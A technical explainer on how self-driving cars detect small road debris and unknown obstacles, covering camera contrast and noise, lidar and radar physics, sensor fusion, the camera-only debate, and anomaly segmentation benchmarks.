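The Rose criterion, a common rule of thumb, calls for a CNR of at least 5 for reliable detection, as Oncology Medical Physics' *Image Quality Metrics* explains for medical images. The debris easily meets this criterion in good light but falls far short in the dark. When shot noise dominates, the CNR is the contrast multiplied by the square root of the total number of electrons collected from the object. Debris with 2% contrast therefore needs about 62,500 electrons to reach 5, or around 2,100 in each of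 30 pixels. The telephoto camera spreads the object over 16 times as many pixels. If each pixel still collects 100 electrons, the CNR quadruples to 4.2, slightly below the criterion.

Koren converts such ratios into error rates. His measure is the SNR of an ideal observer, a theoretical detector that makes the best possible use of the image. Kane (2019), in *Signal detection theory and automotive imaging*, had already recommended it for judging whether a car's camera can detect an object. For a uniform object, no blur and noise that is independent from pixel to pixel, it equals the CNR above. The probability of error is

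½ erfc(SNRi / (2√2))

where SNRi is the ideal observer's ratio and erfc is a standard function for the tails of a bell curve. A ratio of 11 gives roughly one error in 50 million decisions. A ratio of 5 gives 0.6%, and a ratio of 1 gives about 30%, where pure guessing would give 50%. Koren describes the formula as still somewhat experimental.

An error rate of 0.6% applies to a single decision about a single place. If the road fills a tenth of the image, it contains about 28,000 patches of 30 pixels, and that error rate would produce around 170 false alarms in every frame. To reduce them, the detector has to raise its threshold, which adds misses, or wait for the object to reappear in later frames, while the car travels 30 metres every second. The Rose criterion is therefore better treated as a minimum for a driving system than as a target.

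Camera tests often use much stronger contrasts than this. Koren's preferred test edge is four times as bright on one side as on the other, which he considers typical of neutral-coloured cars and clothes against concrete. The ideal observer's ratio is proportional to Michelson contrast, the difference between two brightnesses divided by their sum. This contrast is 0.6 for the test edge and about 0.01 for the debris, so a camera that scores 300 on the chart would score about 5 on debris of the same size.

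### When asphalt texture sets the limit

Real asphalt is not uniform. Stones, tar and worn patches make some pixels brighter than others, and this clutter grows in proportion to the light. If the texture has a standard deviation of 5% of the road's brightness, it adds (0.05N)² under the square root. For the same debris,

CNR = 0.02N × √30 / √(N + r² + D + (0.05N)²)

| Electrons per pixel | CNR with sensor noise only | CNR with 5% texture added |
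|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 2.1 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 2.2 |

At 100 electrons per pixel, sensor noise is still the larger problem. Texture overtakes shot noise at about 400 electrons, and beyond a few thousand, more light hardly improves the CNR. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 electrons raises it by less than 2%. The CNR can never exceed (0.02/0.05) × √30, or 2.2, because a brighter lamp or a longer exposure strengthens the signals from the debris and the stones equally. An expensive low-noise sensor would therefore do little to help detect this object in daylight.

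Even a CNR of 2.2 is probably too high, because the factor √n requires the errors in different pixels to be independent. EMVA explicitly assumes this for sensor noise, both between pixels and from one image to the next. The assumption does not hold for asphalt, where a dark repair may cover dozens of neighbouring pixels. If the texture in any two of the object's pixels has a correlation of ρ, then n pixels are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the tread's 30 pixels are equivalent to 4.4, and the CNR at 10,000 electrons falls to about 0.8. The telephoto camera's 480 pixels are equivalent to about 5, which gives a CNR of about 0.9.

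Image processing breaks the assumption too. EMVA's linear method can't be used after denoising, sharpening or debayering, which reconstructs full colour from single-colour pixels. Denoising can also erase faint debris, because a common type of filter described by Koren smooths everything except sharp edges, and a 2% difference is too small to count as one. Image Engineering's *Contrast Signal-to-Noise Ratio (CSNR)* notes that SNR can improve when processing reduces both noise and contrast, even though the object has become harder to detect. This is one argument for training detectors on raw images.

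The ceiling of 2.2 applies to a detector that only compares average brightness. A neural network can also learn that asphalt is grainy and a metal panel is smooth, or that a long straight edge is unusual in the middle of a lane. Such patterns could make debris detectable despite its low CNR, if the camera resolves them. An image of 30 pixels shows little of these patterns, so the telephoto camera's extra pixels may help the network even though they barely improve the comparison of average brightness.

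### Debris the colour of the vehicle behind it

Suppose the silver panel is about a metre high and 90 metres ahead, which is the distance a car travelling at 30 m/s needs to stop on a dry road. The silver car is 130 metres ahead and also travelling at 30 m/s. In the image, the upper part of the panel overlaps the car. If their brightness and colour match exactly, the numerator of the CNR formula is zero there, and no amount of extra light or pixels will make the boundary visible.

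If the detector puts the panel and the car in one box, it can assign the car's distance to the panel. Depth software can make a similar mistake because it compares small details in two camera views or in successive frames, and plain silver paint has few. Many methods fill such gaps from neighbouring pixels, which can give the panel the car's distance of 130 metres.

The lower part of the panel has road behind it, so its bottom edge should remain visible. For a camera 1.4 metres above the road, the ground at 90 metres appears about 114 pixels below the horizon in the telephoto image, and the ground at 130 metres about 79 pixels below. Software that estimates distance from the point where an object meets the road would place the merged object at 90 metres and brake. This error is on the safe side, but the estimate is sensitive to the car's tilt. If the nose tips by just over a quarter of a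 degree and the software does not correct for it, the tilt can cancel the 35-pixel difference between the two distances.

Shape also helps when debris matches the road. Seen from 1.4 metres up, a flat stain 100 metres away would have to be about 12 metres long to look as tall as an object 15 cm high. An ordinary tar patch is much shorter, so at a distance it looks like a thin line, while debris still has visible height. A shadow under the panel can add a dark lower edge, but it fades under cloud and may blend with the shadow of the car ahead.

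Parallax, an object's apparent shift between two viewpoints, does not in principle depend on colour. With two telephoto cameras 30 cm apart, the panel shifts by 24 pixels between the images and the car by 17. With wide-angle cameras, the shifts are only about 6 and 4 pixels. The software still has to find a feature to match in both images, such as the panel's lower edge, a door handle or a scratch.

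A single camera can get a similar cue from movement. In half a second, the self-driving car gets 15 metres closer to the stationary panel, while its distance to the silver car stays the same. A panel first seen at 105 metres therefore looks 17% larger at 90 metres, while the silver car looks the same size. The self-driving car travels those 15 metres while waiting for this change, so the camera has to pick out the panel earlier than the braking formula alone suggests. Lidar and radar avoid the wait by measuring distance directly, if enough of their signal returns.

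Cameras that record other wavelengths can distinguish some materials that look the same colour. Two materials may look alike to an ordinary camera under one light but reflect different mixtures of wavelengths, an effect called metamerism. Li, Shah and colleagues (2025) show in *CSNR and JMIM Based Spectral Band Selection for Reducing Metamerism in Urban Driving* that clothing and asphalt can be nearly identical in a colour image but clearly different across 128 narrow bands. They chose three bands, including one in the near-infrared at 895 nanometres, and increased the simplest measure of the difference between road users and background by 70%.

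That result describes how far apart the materials are in the data. Li and colleagues chose their bands from 30 small patches of material in daylight and did not test whether a detector using those bands missed fewer people. Narrow bands also collect fewer photons, which lowers the SNR at night, when contrast is already poor. The method would help with the silver panel only if the two silvers were different paints, since a door from the same model of car would match in every band.

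### What the IEEE standard measures

The Standard for Automotive System Image Quality, published by the engineering association IEEE (2024), sets out common tests for car cameras. One of its contrast measures, contrast transfer accuracy (formerly contrast detection probability, or CDP), is the probability that the contrast measured by a camera is within a given tolerance of the contrast in the scene. The evaluator sets the tolerance to suit the application.

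Imatest's *Contrast Detection Probability* gives the calculation. The software compares pixels from two patches and builds up the distribution of the contrasts it finds. CDP is the share of that distribution between a lower and an upper limit:

CDP = ∫ p(C) dC, from the lower limit to the upper limit

Here p(C) is the probability density of measuring a contrast C. Imatest's software offers Michelson contrast or Weber contrast (the difference between the two brightnesses divided by the lower one). In its example, the scores across a 20-patch chart range from 1 to 0.038. Imatest based this calculation on an early draft of the standard, and its *IEEE 2020-2024 Support* says the final standard uses a different version.

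For the debris with 2% contrast and a tolerance from 1% to 3%, CDP is the probability that the measured contrast falls within those limits. When single pixels are compared, this probability is about 52% for a camera collecting 10,000 electrons and about 5% at 100 electrons. The drop correctly reflects the loss of light, but the comparison ignores the object's size, so 52% looks poor for an object with a CNR of 11. Averaged over 30 pixels, the measured contrast would fall within the limits more than 99.9% of the time.

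Image Engineering measured CDP in a laboratory with six light boxes, at brightnesses from about 0.005 to 50,000 candelas per square metre. One single-exposure camera did well in bright light and poorly in dim light, and its score fell to zero once the pixels saturated. The tests took place at room temperature in a tunnel that kept out stray light, so a hot camera facing a low sun would probably do worse.

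CDP has a weakness with dark targets such as black tyre tread. In *Comparison of Detectability Index and Contrast Detection Probability*, Jenkin (2019) compared CDP with a detector matched to the target and found that CDP did not track the detector's performance when targets were darker than their background. In *Fast Prediction of Contrast Detection Probability*, Jenkin (2020) showed that the Weber version of CDP can give the same score to patches with different contrasts when the stronger contrast comes from darkening one of them.

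The standard's other contrast measure, from Jenkin's later paper *Contrast Signal to Noise Ratio* (2021), is the average measured contrast divided by its standard deviation. It still varies in conditions where CDP has levelled off. A constant that depends on the target's size converts it into an estimate of the ideal observer's signal-to-noise ratio. For the debris, the contrast signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.4 per pixel in good light and 0.14 in the dark.

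Neither measure solves the problem of matching colours. A camera that measures zero contrast between two identical silvers is accurate, but the panel is still invisible. Geese (2020) proposed a related measure, colour separation probability, in *Automotive Image Quality Concepts for the next SAE levels*. It accounts for metamerism and shot noise, and could show how often a camera separates two similar colours, but it cannot help the camera separate identical ones. Tests with uniform light boxes also leave out asphalt texture, which limits detection of the 2% debris in daylight.

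There is some evidence that image measurements predict how well neural networks detect objects. In *Information Capacity as a Predictor of Perception Performance*, Geever, Brophy and colleagues (2026) placed people and cars on a simulated test chart and varied its contrast and blur. They measured information capacity, which combines contrast, sharpness and noise into the number of bits each pixel can convey. Detection accuracy stayed roughly constant above 0.25 bits per pixel for every network they tested. Information capacity also predicted the accuracy of one network, YOLOv10m, much better than a standard sharpness measure did.

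The 0.25-bit threshold comes from a preliminary study of familiar objects on a synthetic chart, so it may not hold for torn rubber on patched asphalt. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead evaluates the whole perception system, using a measure that accounts for uncertainty in the system's output and a dataset recorded in rain. Engineers can compare a distance measured this way directly with the 90 or 128 metres the car needs to stop, but only for the kinds of object tested.

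## Choosing and combining cameras, lidar and radar

A telephoto camera can put 480 pixels on a strip of tyre tread 100 metres away and still fail to detect it, because the tread is nearly as dark as the road. Lidar and radar measure other properties of the tread, so they may detect it when the camera does not. How much they help depends on the object, the weather and the rule the software uses to combine the readings.

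### Four objects in front of a camera

Suppose a strip of tyre tread, a wooden beam, a steel ramp and a cardboard box lie on the road, each about 15 cm high. By day, the beam and the box stand out because bare wood and cardboard are much lighter than asphalt, but the tread does not. The ramp's brightness is unpredictable because smooth steel partly mirrors its surroundings, so it looks bright where it reflects the sky and grey where it reflects the road.

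At night the light comes from the headlights and weakens with the square of the distance, so an object twice as far away sends a quarter as many photons to each pixel. The beam and the box still stand out at moderate distances. The tread is harder to see because it reflects very little light, and the ramp is harder to see because its slope reflects most of the light upwards, away from the camera.

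Fog makes all four objects harder to detect. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast. If visibility is 100 metres, an object 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. At night, the droplets also scatter light from the headlights back into the lens.

### What lidar gets back

For an object wider than the laser beam, the returning light is proportional to

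ρ × e^(−2αd) / d²

Here ρ is the share of light the surface reflects, d is the distance, and α is the rate at which fog removes light per metre. The factor of 2 accounts for the light crossing the fog twice. In clear air α is close to zero, so a surface that reflects a quarter as much light can be detected only half as far away.

The lidar used for Volvo Cars' *Cirrus dataset* has a range of more than 200 metres for a surface that reflects 10% of the light. The table uses 200 metres as the starting point, with assumed reflectivities of 2.5% for tread, 10% for dull steel, and 40% for wood and cardboard. These reflectivities are illustrative, since real surfaces vary with dirt, water and angle.

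| Object | Lidar range, clear air | Lidar range, 100 m visibility | Radar return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre tread | 100 m | 35 m | Weak, but stronger if the rubber contains steel cord |
| Wooden beam | Over 250 m | 62 m | Weak when dry |
| Steel ramp | 200 m | 48 m | Strong if a face or corner points back at the radar, otherwise weak |
| Cardboard box | Over 250 m | 62 m | Very weak if empty |

In clear air, the tread's range of 100 metres is just enough for a car at 30 m/s to stop on a dry road, but not on a wet one. In the fog, none of the four ranges is enough at that speed. Doubling the range in clear air would take four times the laser energy, and Pandharipande and colleagues note that safety rules limit how much energy a sensor may emit.

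Fog and rain also create false lidar returns. Valentina Donzella of the University of Warwick, whose group tested lidar in simulated rain, explains in Grant's *Seeing in the rain* (2022) that some pulses bounce off droplets and register as objects, and that the usable range shrinks. In the dark, though, lidar works the same as in daylight, according to Lambert's *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* (2026). It may even work slightly better, because sunlight adds noise to the detector.

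These ranges assume that a laser pulse hits the object, which is far from certain for something small. Beams separated by 0.1° are 17.5 cm apart at 100 metres, so at most one row of beams can hit an object 15 cm high, and one does in about 86% of positions. If the object is 60 cm wide, that row produces three or four points on it. At 50 metres the same object gets about 12 points. A lidar that spreads 64 lines evenly over 30°, as in one of the two scan patterns in the Volvo dataset, leaves gaps of 83 cm at 100 metres, and most scans would miss the object.

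One row of points is also hard to tell from the road. If the lidar sits two metres above the ground and a beam hits the middle of the tread at 100 metres, the same beam would have reached the asphalt about four metres further on if the tread weren't there. Lidar measures distance far more accurately than that, but the software has to estimate where the asphalt should be. The points are only 7.5 cm above the road, so an error of 0.04° in the estimated slope is enough to make them seem to lie on it. Repeated scans help, since a lidar scanning ten times a second collects about 30 points from the tread in a second, but the car travels 30 metres in that time.

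### What radar gets back

A radar return weakens with the fourth power of distance, because the waves spread out on the way to the object and again on the way back. Its strength also depends on the object's radar cross-section, which measures how strongly the object reflects radio waves back towards the radar. If one object has a sixteenth of the cross-section of another, the radar can therefore detect it only up to half the distance.

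Dry wood and cardboard let most radar waves through, so radar may miss an empty box but detect a metal tool inside it. Steel reflects nearly everything, though not always back to the car. Car radars use wavelengths of about 4 millimetres. At that wavelength, a flat steel face 30 cm across reflects a beam less than 1° wide. If a steel ramp's surface tilts away from the radar by more than that, the radar receives only the weaker reflections from the ramp's edges and brackets.

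Fog and darkness hardly affect radar. Its main weakness is that it measures direction imprecisely. A radar's beam width is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna, so an antenna 10 cm wide has a beam of about 2.2°. At 100 metres, that beam is 3.9 metres across, which is wider than most lanes. Pandharipande and colleagues describe how radars can measure direction more precisely by using each pairing of a transmitter with a receiver as a separate antenna element. Twelve transmitters and 16 receivers then work like 192 elements, and some commercial designs reach about 2,000.

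Radar measures speed well, so it can distinguish the silver panel, which the self-driving car is approaching, from the silver car, which stays the same distance ahead. But it cannot use speed to distinguish the panel from manhole covers, crash barriers and overhead signs, because they are all stationary. A sign five metres above the road is only about 3° higher than the panel at 100 metres, and a radar with poor vertical resolution cannot separate them. Many systems therefore ignore stationary returns unless another sensor confirms them, so they can miss lost cargo, which is nearly always stationary.

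Radar processing also discards information before any such filter runs. A common detector compares the power in each cell (one combination of distance and speed) with the average power in nearby cells. A steel barrier beside a wooden beam raises that average, and with it the detection threshold, so the detector may miss the beam. Pandharipande and colleagues suggest that the full map of returned power may hold more information about weak and stationary objects than the short list of points the detector keeps. A neural network can learn directly from that map, but this takes more computation.

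### Thermal and gated cameras

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. A cat of any colour stands out against cold tarmac, and a tread that has just come off a truck may still be warm. A beam that has lain on the road all night will be nearly the same temperature as its surroundings, so it stands out less. Grant reports that thermal cameras were still relatively expensive in 2022, and that they don't work behind windscreens with ultraviolet protection, so they can't be mounted where the wipers would keep their view clear.

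A gated camera fires a short laser flash and opens its shutter after a set delay, so it records only light from a chosen range of distances. Light takes about 600 nanoseconds to travel to a silver panel 90 metres away and back, and about 867 nanoseconds for a silver car at 130 metres. A shutter open from 550 to 700 nanoseconds after the flash would record the panel but not the car, even if their paint were identical. It would also exclude most of the light scattered by nearby fog.

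### The "Too Tiny to See" benchmark

In 2019, *A Novel Multi-layer Framework for Tiny Obstacle Discovery* described obstacles 15 to 30 cm high as hard to find in lidar or stereo data from as little as 30 metres away. In *Too Tiny to See* (2026), Miekkala, Brucker and colleagues compared newer sensors at distances of up to 90 metres. They placed pallets, tyres, exhaust parts, bumpers and a motorcyclist dummy on roads in North America in summer and on a snow-covered highway in northern Europe in winter. The recording vehicles were stationary.

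The researchers compared two lidars, a 128-line Velodyne and a 64-line Luminar, with four ways of calculating depth from images:

- a network that combines a pair of gated cameras with a pair of RCCB cameras, which have clear filters in place of green ones and so collect more light
- a stereo network using the RCCB pair alone
- the same stereo network using an ordinary colour pair
- Metric3Dv2, a general-purpose depth model, using a single colour camera

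To score each method, they made a detailed 3D model of every object and aligned it with the measured points. A neural network trained to classify shapes processed both the model and the points, and the score is the difference between its internal values for the two. They also calculated conventional depth error. The table averages the results in the paper's supplement over five distances in summer (30 to 90 metres) and three in winter (25 to 75 metres). Lower is better in every column.

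| Method | Shape score, summer | Shape score, winter | Depth error, summer | Depth error, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated and RCCB stereo | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| Single colour camera | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| RCCB stereo | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Colour stereo | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Luminar lidar | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Velodyne lidar | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

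The depth error and the shape score rank the sensors in nearly opposite order. Lidar points are accurate but few, and the depth error counts only places where both the measurement and the model have data, so it leaves out the parts of the object that a lidar missed. Cameras produce dense shapes but tend to smooth distant objects into the road. On average, every camera method beat both lidars on the shape score.

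This is evidence that cameras preserve more of a small object's shape, which matters for deciding whether a car can drive over it. It is weaker evidence about detection, because the researchers already knew where each object was and did not count misses or false alarms. Aligning the model with the measured points can also hide an error in the object's overall distance, and the car needs that distance for braking. The ranking also depends partly on the scoring network. With two of the three alternative networks that Miekkala and colleagues tried, the Luminar lidar ranked above colour stereo at 75 metres in winter.

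The winning method also lights the scene with its own laser, so its success does not support relying on passive cameras. Four of the benchmark's authors had developed that method earlier. The single camera is better evidence because it scored about as well as the RCCB pair, even though, according to the supplement, the researchers did not adapt its depth model to their data. The main paper, however, says they fine-tuned every method.

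### Early, intermediate and late fusion

Software can fuse sensor data at three stages of processing. In early fusion, it combines raw or nearly raw data, for example by attaching a lidar distance to each matching camera pixel. This keeps the most information but requires very accurate alignment. A pointing error of 0.1° shifts a lidar point by about 13 pixels in the telephoto image. The tread at 100 metres is only 11 pixels high, so its lidar distance would be attached to the road beside it.

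In intermediate fusion, a separate network turns each sensor's data into features, which are numerical descriptions of edges, surfaces and motion. The software places these features on a shared map, often a grid of the road seen from above, and another network uses them to detect objects. Small alignment errors matter less with this method, and the network can learn which sensor is more reliable in which conditions. But it can also learn to depend too heavily on one sensor, and engineers usually have to retrain the network when they change the hardware.

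In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software combines their lists of objects. Engineers can test each detector separately and keep one running if the other fails. However, each detector applies its threshold before it shares anything. Suppose the tread has a contrast-to-noise ratio of 4 in both the camera and lidar data, and each detector requires 5. Neither list will include the tread. If the noise in the two sensors is independent, combining the signals before applying a threshold gives a ratio of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, which is above the required 5.

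This difference should matter most for small debris in poor light. *LiDAR guided Small obstacle Segmentation* (2020) introduced a dataset that pairs a camera with a 16-beam lidar and labels stones, bricks, dogs and other objects smaller than a car wheel. When Chan and colleagues tested camera-only methods on its images, many of which are dark or blurred, the methods mostly missed the obstacles.

### Two sensors that each miss 5%

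Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles, and their misses are independent. If the car reacts when either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses only the obstacles that both sensors miss, which is 0.25% of them (0.05 × 0.05). If it reacts only when both sensors detect an obstacle, it misses every obstacle that at least one sensor misses, which is 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

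The "both" rule, which requires two sensors to detect an obstacle, misses more real obstacles than one sensor alone, but it nearly eliminates false alarms. If each sensor independently reports a phantom obstacle in 1% of empty scenes, the "both" rule gives a false alarm in 0.01% of them, compared with 1.99% for the "either" rule, which accepts a detection from either sensor. Tesla's early automatic braking, which did not react to the trailers in Florida, used a "both" rule.

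Real misses are not independent. Suppose 1% of situations defeat both sensors, while each still misses 5% overall. In the other 99% of situations, each sensor must then miss about 4.04%. Under the "either" rule, the car misses

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² = 0.0116

or 1.16%. That is 116 obstacles in 10,000 instead of 25. Most of the remaining misses come from the shared failures, so better sensors barely help: if each sensor's overall miss rate fell from 5% to 3% but the same 1% still defeated both, the combined rate would fall only to 1.04%. A third sensor with the same blind spot could not bring it below 1% either.

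A second sensor is most valuable if it fails in different situations from the first. Heavy spray can degrade a camera and a lidar at the same time, and researchers have built objects to evade both. Detectors for different sensors can also miss the same objects because engineers trained them on the same list of categories, a problem that adding hardware does not fix.

### The dispute over camera-only driving

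Tesla dropped radar from its cars in 2021. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation that "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR". He added that people drive with eyes and brains, so cameras and neural networks should be the general solution. The post gives no measurements.

A second sensor can make an estimate noisier if the software combines the measurements badly. Suppose the camera measures an object's sideways position with a typical error of 0.2 metres and the radar with 0.6. A plain average of the two has an error of 0.32 metres, which is worse than the camera alone, while a correctly weighted average has an error of 0.19 metres, which is slightly better. Musk's claim can therefore be true of a particular fusion system, but it isn't true of radar in general, because a second measurement never makes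 the estimate worse when the weights are correct and the errors are independent.

Correct weights are hard to find, though. When radar reports an overhead sign as an obstacle and the camera shows a clear road, the software has a fraction of a second to choose which reading to use. In 2025, according to DonanımHaber, Musk argued that such conflicts between sensors make cars less safe. His argument is more serious when it rests on the difficulty of finding correct weights. Dropping radar removes the conflict, but it also removes the warning when the radar is right.

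The other argument for leaving out lidar and radar is cost. Gândul's *Elon Musk promite să inunde un întreg oraș cu robotaxiuri fără volan* notes that this could make each robotaxi much cheaper and speed up expansion, if the system proves safe. The cost advantage is probably shrinking. Waymo (2026) says lidar has become much cheaper over five years and its sixth-generation system needs less than half as many cameras as the previous one, although it publishes no prices.

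Supporters of Tesla's camera-only approach can cite its million unsupervised robotaxi miles and the cameras' better shape scores in "Too Tiny to See". Waymo's cars hit a utility pole and entered a flood despite having lidar and radar, because both failures came after detection. According to Electrek (2026), Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts that cameras alone can make a good driver-assistance system but objects to removing the driver from such a system.

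Waymo and others argue for combining cameras, lidar and radar because the sensors fail for different physical reasons. Glare and darkness weaken a camera image but barely affect radar, and lidar can detect a grey object on grey ground. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) presents the company's record as proof that driverless operation at scale needs all three. The record shows that the combination works, but not that each sensor is necessary, since Waymo's cars also rely on detailed maps and a separate system that checks every planned path. Playtech's *Fostul șef Tesla Autopilot critică dur strategia lui Elon Musk* reports that Sterling Anderson, who once ran Tesla's Autopilot programme, considers Tesla's camera-only position close to dogma, because radar measures speed directly and works through fog, glare and dust. Anderson is now chief product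 officer at General Motors, which is building a system with all three sensors.

The most direct evidence against relying on cameras comes from Tesla's cars. NHTSA has examined nine crashes in conditions such as glare, fog and dust. Jalopnik quotes the agency's finding that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is good at detecting large metal objects such as vehicles, but the finding does not show how many of the crashes it would have prevented, since the software would still have had to rely on the radar data.

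Musk's example of "grey kittens on grey tarmac" at night is a good test of what lidar adds. A car at 50 km/h needs about 23 metres to stop on a dry road. At that distance, lidar beams 0.1° apart put roughly 23 points on an animal 15 cm high and 25 cm long, which is a strong signal, and they do so in complete darkness and whatever the animal's colour. At motorway speed, the car has to detect the animal at 90 metres, where the beams would put about two points on it. The case for lidar is therefore strongest on dark city streets, where Tesla's robotaxis have had to stop early. Lidar does not guarantee the animal's safety, since a Waymo car with lidar has also run over a cat.

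### What current fleets carry

Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night* gives the sensor counts for Waymo's newest system and says Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars operate around the clock. TMTPost's *让人类交出方向盘* gives the size of Tesla's fleet.

| Fleet | Sensors | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, sixth generation | 13 cameras, 4 lidars, 6 radars | Driverless, day and night |
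| Tesla robotaxis | Cameras, without lidar or radar | 476 cars registered in Texas in September 2026; the Austin service closed at 11 pm in October |
| Zoox, as of 2022 | Cameras, lidar, radar and thermal cameras | Robotaxi, then in testing |
| General Motors, planned for 2028 | Cameras, lidar and radar | Privately owned cars whose drivers may look away in approved conditions |

Waymo's and Tesla's crash rates can't settle the dispute over camera-only driving because the fleets differ in too many other ways. They drive different roads at different hours, and Electrek calculated in August 2026 that Waymo covered 380,000 driverless miles in a day, as many as Tesla had accumulated in a year. A fairer test would use one company's recorded drives to train one version of the software on all the sensors and another on the cameras alone, then count the obstacles each version misses at the car's stopping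 distance.

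## Detecting objects that no trained category covers

A lidar return or a sharper image prevents a collision only if the software treats the object as an obstacle. Software trained on a fixed list of categories may not treat a loose door panel or a strip of tyre tread as one. Researchers have tried to solve this with anomaly scores, which measure how poorly a pixel or region fits the known categories, and with geometric methods, which look for anything that stands up from the road.

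### How an unknown object becomes "road"

A segmentation network labels each pixel using its colour and surroundings. In the training images, a dark pixel surrounded by asphalt is nearly always road. Black tyre tread lying in a lane has much the same colour and surroundings, so the network may label it "road" with high confidence. This is a worse error than labelling it "wall", because the planner treats road as free to drive on.

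The simplest anomaly score is

score = 1 − highest category probability

The table applies it to three pixels, using made-up probabilities for a network with 19 categories.

| Pixel | Road | Car | Wall | Other 16 combined | Anomaly score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear asphalt | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Blue plastic barrel | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Silver door panel | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

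A threshold of 0.5 flags the barrel but misses the panel, which looks so much like car bodywork that it scores almost as low as clear asphalt. Lowering the threshold to 0.03 would flag the panel, but also many ordinary pixels. For example, a pixel on a kerb might score 0.5 because its probability is split evenly between "road" and "pavement".

### Average precision and FPR95

Researchers usually compare anomaly scores using average precision (AP) and FPR95, neither of which requires them to choose a threshold in advance. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, where precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous and recall is the share of anomalous pixels that the software flags. AP covers all thresholds, and a perfect score is 100%. FPR95 is the percentage of normal pixels that the software flags when the threshold is set so that it flags 95% of anomalous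 pixels. Lower is better.

Chan and colleagues measured the simple score's AP and FPR95 on their SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark. The benchmark's anomaly track has 100 web photographs, with objects outside the Cityscapes categories anywhere in the scene. Its obstacle track has 327 images and evaluates only the road area. On the anomaly track, the simple score had an AP of 28% and an FPR95 of 72%, so catching 95% of the anomalous pixels required flagging nearly three quarters of the normal ones. A random score would have had an AP of about 14%, the share of evaluated pixels that are anomalous.

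The share of anomalous pixels also affects what a given FPR95 means in practice. With an FPR95 of 2.5% on the anomaly track, about 86% of the flagged pixels would be real anomalies. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019) includes Fishyscapes Lost and Found, a set of street images with much smaller objects, where anomalies cover only 0.23% of the image. At the same FPR95, only about 10% of the pixels flagged there would be real anomalies.

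AP and FPR95 are both calculated over pixels, so one large object outweighs many small ones. Chan and colleagues therefore counted objects as well. The best method they tested on the obstacle track had an AP of 85% and an FPR95 of 0.8%, yet it missed 136 of the 388 obstacles, even though an overlap of just over a quarter counted as a detection. It also produced 151 false detections. The benchmark's default procedure on this track discards flagged areas smaller than 50 pixels, so it would discard the tread that covers 30 pixels in a wide camera at 100 metres. None of these figures can be converted directly into false alarms per kilometre.

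A method can recognise that an image is unusual without locating the unusual object. *AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni et al., 2026) tested eight methods on simulated roads after training them only on normal scenes. One of them, PatchCore, stores typical image patches and measures how far each new patch is from the nearest stored one. It separated anomalous images from normal ones almost perfectly, but its average precision for individual pixels was between 2% and 9%. Recognising that an image is anomalous might be enough to alert a driver, but a driverless car also needs the object's location.

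### Better scores for single pixels

One weakness of the simple score is that softmax depends only on the differences between the network's internal values, called logits. If the network gives "road" a logit of 10 and each of the other 18 categories a logit of 5, the probability of road is 0.89. With logits of 3 and −2, the probability is still 0.89, although the evidence for road is much weaker. Using the highest logit as the score distinguishes these two cases. Comparing that logit with the normal value for its category refines the score further, since a logit of 8 might be low for road but high for a bicycle.

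In results collected by Yan and Elger (2026) in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, AP on Fishyscapes Lost and Found rises from 6% for the simple score to 19% for the highest logit and 37% for the standardised version. None of these scores requires retraining the network. But they do little to help detect the silver panel if its logit for "car" is as high as a real car's.

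Another approach calculates a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a pixel's features are for known objects and for unknown ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that learning to distinguish the two groups directly is more robust than modelling each one accurately.

*PixOOD* (Vojíř, Šochman and Matas, 2025) calculates such a ratio without using examples of anomalies. A general-purpose vision network, DINOv2, first converts each patch of 14 by 14 pixels into 1,024 numbers. PixOOD stores up to 1,000 typical patches for each known category, because parts of the same object, such as a car's wheel and windscreen, can look different. For each new patch, it measures the distance to the nearest stored patch and the output of a small classifier. It calculates the likelihood ratio from these two measurements, using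 a very broad distribution to represent unknown objects.

A final PixOOD score of 0.95 means that 5% of the known training data looked at least as unusual. Engineers can therefore choose the share of normal material they are willing to flag, although that share will hold on a new road only if the road resembles the training data. Speed is a more immediate problem. At its best-performing setting, PixOOD takes 4.7 seconds to process an image of about 2,000 by 1,000 pixels, and a car at 30 m/s travels 141 metres in that time. A coarser setting takes 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 36 metres.

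### Scores for whole regions

Scoring pixels separately can leave holes in real objects and produce isolated false alarms. Mask-based networks instead divide the image into regions and classify each region as a whole, as Grcic (2023) describes in *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation*. Each of the network's queries produces a mask (a map of the pixels it covers) and a set of category probabilities. For each category, the software multiplies every query's mask value at a pixel by its probability for that category and adds the results. The pixel's anomaly score is 1 minus the highest total.

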